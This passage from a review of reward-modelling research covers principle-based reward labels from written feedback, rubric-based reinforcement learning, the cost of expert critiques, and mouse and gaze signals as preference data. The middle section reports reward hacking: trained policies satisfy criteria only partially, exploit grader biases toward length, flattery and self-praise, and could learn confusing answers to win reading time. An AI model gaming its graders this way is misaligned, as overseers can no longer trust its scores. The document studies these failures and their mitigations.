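### Splitting a comment into yes-or-no questions

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) converts written comments, which people already produce in large numbers, into labels that a reward model can learn from. The NVIDIA team started with about 40,000 prompts with two responses each, on which more than 7,000 annotators had written paragraphs of feedback. A language model, DeepSeek V3, extracted principles from each paragraph and gave each a verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". It had to cite the words that supported each one. The team then trained the reward model to predict, yes or no, whether a response to a prompt satisfies a given principle.

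Wang and colleagues state the principle because people upvote for different reasons. The top comment in some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics site it is usually the most correct. They judge one response at a time because reviewers rarely compare two things explicitly. They use only two values to avoid poorly calibrated scores, which they consider a worse problem when rating a single quality such as conciseness.

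The filtering shows how hard it is to get consistent information out of prose. The team kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had raised a similar one. Of 1.2 million extracted principles, about 100,000 remained, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. The filter was deliberately strict and left an average of 1.27 principles per comment, so a paragraph of human writing becomes one or two binary labels. Unlike a thumbs-up, these labels name the quality being judged. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126 extractions, and their majority verdict agreed with 88.9% of them.

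On JudgeBench, a test of reward models, the principle-based model scored 76.3%, compared with 68.9% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences over the same responses. But the developers told the principle-based model which principle to apply to each category of question, and a Bradley–Terry model cannot use that information. When they used accuracy as the principle for every question, the principle-based model's score fell to 70.9%.

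The team then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with each kind of reward. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user questions, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the principles and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. This comparison is also biased towards the principles, because the principle-based reward model wrote out its reasoning before each judgment and the Bradley–Terry model didn't. The evidence supports naming the principle but doesn't show how much of the eight-point lead comes from doing so.

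### When the policy learns the criteria

Named criteria give the policy a clearer target, but it can also meet them in unintended ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using rubrics of weighted yes-or-no criteria. Three models stronger than the training grader then graded the same responses against the same criteria.

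With GPT-4o mini as the grader, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the medical criteria it counted as newly satisfied early in training. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a much stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or only mentioned the right topic, and they read unstated claims into the text.

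A better grader doesn't help if the criteria leave something out. After a model was trained with the stronger grader, the three judges preferred its medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the criteria. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

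Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the criteria, which gave about 90% of the weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Someone writing criteria can easily list what a good tax answer should mention, but not every false statement it might add. The researchers show only a correlation, and language models did all the judging. However, doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, and those have a similar but milder imbalance.

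Models can also learn to exploit the grader's biases. Besides the familiar biases toward long answers and flattery, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bias toward responses that assert their own quality.

Several methods help, but none solves the problem completely. Hiding random criteria during training, as Yang and colleagues did, slows the decline. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to decide when to stop training without a stronger judge. They put the criteria in the policy's prompt, collect its responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are without the criteria. This gap narrows while the policy is learning to meet the criteria. In all four of their main runs, it was narrowest within 100 training steps of the point where the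 stronger judges' scores peaked, even though the training grader's scores kept rising. The method could save some of the expert samples that Ye and Benton used for checking, but it can't detect missing criteria.

### The price of an expert's time

Critiques take longer to write than scores, so comparing sample counts alone overstates how much expert time they save. If an expert needs five minutes to read and score a research plan, and fifteen more to write a useful critique, each critique takes as long as four scores. Critiques would then save 60% of the expert's time if they required 10 times fewer samples, but would take a third more time if they required only 3 times fewer. Ye and Benton's lightest setting for research plans used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 at each update. At twenty minutes each, the first batch and one update would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year for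 one person.

Critiques are therefore most attractive when reading the response takes most of the time. Five minutes of writing comments adds little work for a doctor who has already spent an hour on a case report. For a user glancing at a chatbot's answer, writing a sentence may double the effort, and most users don't even click a rating button.

### Signals that cost the user nothing

Users also reveal something about their preferences as they read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied 59 crowd workers who asked language models about topics of their choice in 1,336 sessions. In about half of these, the worker saw two answers side by side and picked the better one. A website logged the mouse's position ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

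Reward models given only the text predicted the workers' choices 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A simple classifier that used the recordings reached 64%. Among its most useful inputs were how long the worker spent on each answer and how far they read. Removing the mouse data lowered its accuracy more than removing the gaze data, especially for long answers, where the worker has to scroll. The team chose the 50 best inputs using all the data, including the test data, so 64% is probably too high. With all the inputs, accuracy was 61%.

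Even 64% is a weak signal. By the formula for noisy labels, one recording would give roughly 0.06 bits of information about which answer the worker preferred. But a recording exists for every user. If one user in a hundred clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, that click gives at most one bit, while recordings from all hundred would give about six.

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small models with DPO on the predicted preferences. On a ten-point scale, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the gain over supervised fine-tuning was 0.12 with the text-only reward model and 0.35 with the classifier that used mouse data but no gaze. The classifier that used both signals had the highest accuracy, but the gain with it was only 0.19. Training on the workers' own explicit choices gave a gain of 0.11. It is odd that training on predictions worked better than training on the choices themselves. The team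 suggests this is because the predictions come with a confidence, which their loss could use. A human check covered only 30 prompts and one model.

This kind of classifier can't replace a reward model, because it needs a person to read each response. It could supply labels for training an ordinary reward model, which would inherit its errors. Some of those errors are probably systematic. People may linger on an answer because it is good or because it is confusing, so a policy trained on reading time for long enough could learn to write confusing answers. There was no sign of this after one round of training, and the answers became shorter.

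The workers in this study had agreed to the recording, and the researchers kept no video. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Users choose to give a thumbs-up, but few know that their mouse movements could be used as training data.
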